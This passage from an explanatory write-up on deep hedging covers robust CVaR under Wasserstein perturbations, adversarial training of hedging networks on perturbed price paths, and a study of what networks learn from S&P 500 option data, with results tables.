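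Here P can be any distribution within a distance δ of the assumed one. One distance used is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount by which outcomes must move to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike the reweighting in the dual formula, this distance allows P to include outcomes that the simulator never produces.

Searching over all distributions looks impossible, but Bartl and colleagues prove that a search over one extra number, m, is enough:

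robust OCE(X) = sup over m ≥ 0 of { OCE(X) with utility u_m − mδ }

where u_m(x) = inf over y of { u(y) + m|x − y| }. One can think of an opponent who may replace any outcome x with a worse outcome y, at a price of m per unit moved.

For CVaR, the result is simply

robust CVaR = CVaR − δ/α

The gamble in the earlier example has a CVaR of −10 at the 20% level. With δ = 0.5, the opponent can lower the worst fifth of outcomes by 2.5, since 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5, so the robust score is −12.5. At the 1% level, the same δ would lower the score by 50.

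The argument extends to any utility whose slope approaches a maximum of K as losses grow, and the deduction is then Kδ. The exponential utility's slope has no maximum, so its robust score is minus infinity for any positive δ under this distance.

The deduction δ/α is the same for every policy, so a bank can use it to decide how much extra capital to hold, but it does not change which hedge is best. Wu and Jaimungal also let an opponent change the distribution of the terminal profit and loss, and found that the resulting hedges for barrier options did better than ordinary hedges when the simulated test market differed from the training market. Their objectives can reward large gains as well as penalise losses, in which case the opponent's effect can differ between policies. For CVaR alone, their approach would in theory leave the best hedge unchanged.

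### Training on perturbed price paths

To change the best hedge under CVaR, the opponent has to change market prices instead of the final profit and loss. The damage then depends on the bank's holdings. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* does this by alternating between an attack and an update:

```
repeat:
    attack:  keep the network and b fixed
             move the simulated prices, within a total budget set by δ,
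             to lower the average of b + u(X − b)
    update:  train the network and b on the moved paths,
             and optionally on the original paths as well
```

The attack can use existing methods because training b with the network makes the objective an ordinary expected value. The paper proves that, for small δ, moving the existing paths is enough to approximate the worst distribution in the Wasserstein ball. Each price moves in the direction that lowers the score, and paths on which the score is more sensitive move further. Each attack takes 20 small steps, so training needs about ten times as much computation as ordinary deep hedging.

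In a Heston market, an ordinary network trained on CVaR scored −1.93 on unchanged paths, −2.15 under attack at δ = 0.05 and −4.59 at δ = 0.3. At δ = 0.05, the correlations between prices on different dates changed by less than 0.005. A bank that checked its simulator only by comparing such correlations would probably miss an error that makes the score 11% worse.

The next table compares the two kinds of training on a million new paths from the same Heston model. The attacks changed both prices and variances.

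| Training paths | CVaR, ordinary training | CVaR, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −6.21 | −2.86 |
| 10,000 | −3.00 | −2.55 |
| 20,000 | −2.20 | −2.11 |
| 50,000 | −1.977 | −1.971 |
| 100,000 | −1.950 | −1.947 |

The advantage of adversarial training is large with 5,000 paths and almost disappears with 100,000. In this test, it mainly stops the network from fitting the peculiarities of a small sample. A bank with a fast simulator could get the same benefit by generating more paths, but a bank that trains on historical data cannot. The pattern was similar when the model's parameters differed by up to 10% between training and testing. In the Black–Scholes model with the entropic measure, the difference was tiny even with 5,000 paths.

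Protecting a network against larger errors slightly lowers its score on unchanged paths. A network trained with δ = 0.1 on 100,000 paths scored −1.98 on these paths, compared with about −1.93 for an ordinary network. Under an attack with δ = 0.5, it scored −4.32, compared with about −7.7 for an ordinary one.

#### A test on five stocks

The paper also tests its networks on real share prices, where they hedge a put option whose payout depends on the average price, under the entropic measure and without trading costs. The networks train on 100,000 paths from a model fitted to the 250 days before 8 March 2020. An alternative training set uses model parameters drawn from the range of estimates since 2008, a method from earlier work on robust hedging. The table gives scores over 300 thirty-day windows between March 2020 and September 2021, with every starting price scaled to 10.

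| Stock | Recent parameters, ordinary | Recent parameters, adversarial | Parameter range, ordinary | Parameter range, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | −0.292 | −0.252 | −0.305 | −0.308 |
| Amazon | −0.297 | −0.241 | −0.301 | −0.315 |
| Berkshire Hathaway | −0.199 | −0.169 | −0.241 | −0.244 |
| Google | −0.261 | −0.240 | −0.380 | −0.397 |
| Microsoft | −0.327 | −0.189 | −0.269 | −0.278 |

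With recent parameters, adversarial training cut the loss by 8% to 42%. With the wider range, adversarial training made every result slightly worse, perhaps because the paths already varied too much. More protection therefore doesn't always help, and the paper lists the choice of δ as a weakness of the method.

The 300 windows overlap, so they cover only about a dozen separate thirty-day periods, all during the pandemic and the recovery. In an earlier test in the same paper, which used only one price path per stock, adversarial training with the wider range gave the best result for Google and Microsoft. The larger test contradicts that result.

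### When a learned relationship weakens

A network can also learn a pattern that held in past markets but later stops holding. Zernikov (2026), in *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, looked for such changes in S&P 500 option prices from 2015 to 2023. For each test year, he trained a network on data ending two years earlier and used the year in between to select the model.

This study is only indirectly relevant to OCEs, because its reward penalises each day's loss and does not reward gains. A profit on Tuesday therefore cannot offset a loss on Monday, whereas an OCE of the total return would count both. The study also sets trading costs to zero.

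The bank in this test owns a call and hedges it by selling the index short. In every year, the network's average short position was smaller than the Black–Scholes delta, by 0.009 to 0.052 units of the index per option. Volatility usually rises when the index falls, which offsets part of the call's loss, so a full Black–Scholes hedge is too large. The networks that François and colleagues trained at the 5% level may have learned a similar correction. Volatility in their simulator also rises after a fall, and the networks' hedges earned less than the delta hedge in a rising market.

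The smaller hedge usually helped. It significantly reduced the downside variance of the final profit and loss in seven of the nine years, and improved the training reward in five. But Zernikov identifies two years in which it failed by other measures:

- In 2022, the S&P 500 fell by about 20%, and the call lost value along with the index on 55% of days. On days when the index fell, higher volatility made up for only 8% of the damage to the call. On the days when both fell, the network's hedge recovered 92% of the average loss on the call, compared with 101% for Black–Scholes, and its total reward was significantly lower.
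- In 2023, volatility hardly responded to the index, so the Black–Scholes hedge matched the call unusually well. The network's final profit and loss had about 70% more variance, mostly because of favourable outcomes.

Two further training runs for each year reproduced both failures. Measured by the CVaR of the final result at the 5% level, which is an OCE, the network still did better than Black–Scholes in all nine years, including 2022 and 2023, although the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level only in 2021. A mean-variance objective, by contrast, would have penalised the network in 2023.

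Zernikov also turned each network into a short formula that a risk manager can inspect. The formula for 2016 adds

σ × (e^m − 2.949)

to the Black–Scholes delta, where σ is the option's implied volatility and m is the forward price of the index divided by the strike price. With m = 1 and σ = 20%, the hedge shrinks by about 0.046. These formulas beat Black–Scholes on CVaR significantly in six years, but they also failed in 2022 and 2023. A readable formula does not remove the dependence on past behaviour, but it makes clear which relationship the bank needs to monitor.

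### Simulated and real markets

Most of this evidence comes from simulators, some fitted to real prices. The tests of drift removal and the comparison by François and colleagues use only simulated test paths. Simulated tests are precise because they can use a million paths, but they can include only errors a researcher thought to introduce.

Real data contain the errors that matter, but far fewer independent cases. Nine years of index prices include at most about 108 separate 21-day periods, and many options in Zernikov's test share the same period. The test on five stocks uses an OCE but no option quotes or trading costs. Kumar's Bitcoin test combined CVaR, real option data and trading costs, but it covered only 16 days, and its networks performed worse than classical hedges. None of these studies tests an OCE-trained network on several years of real option prices with trading costs.
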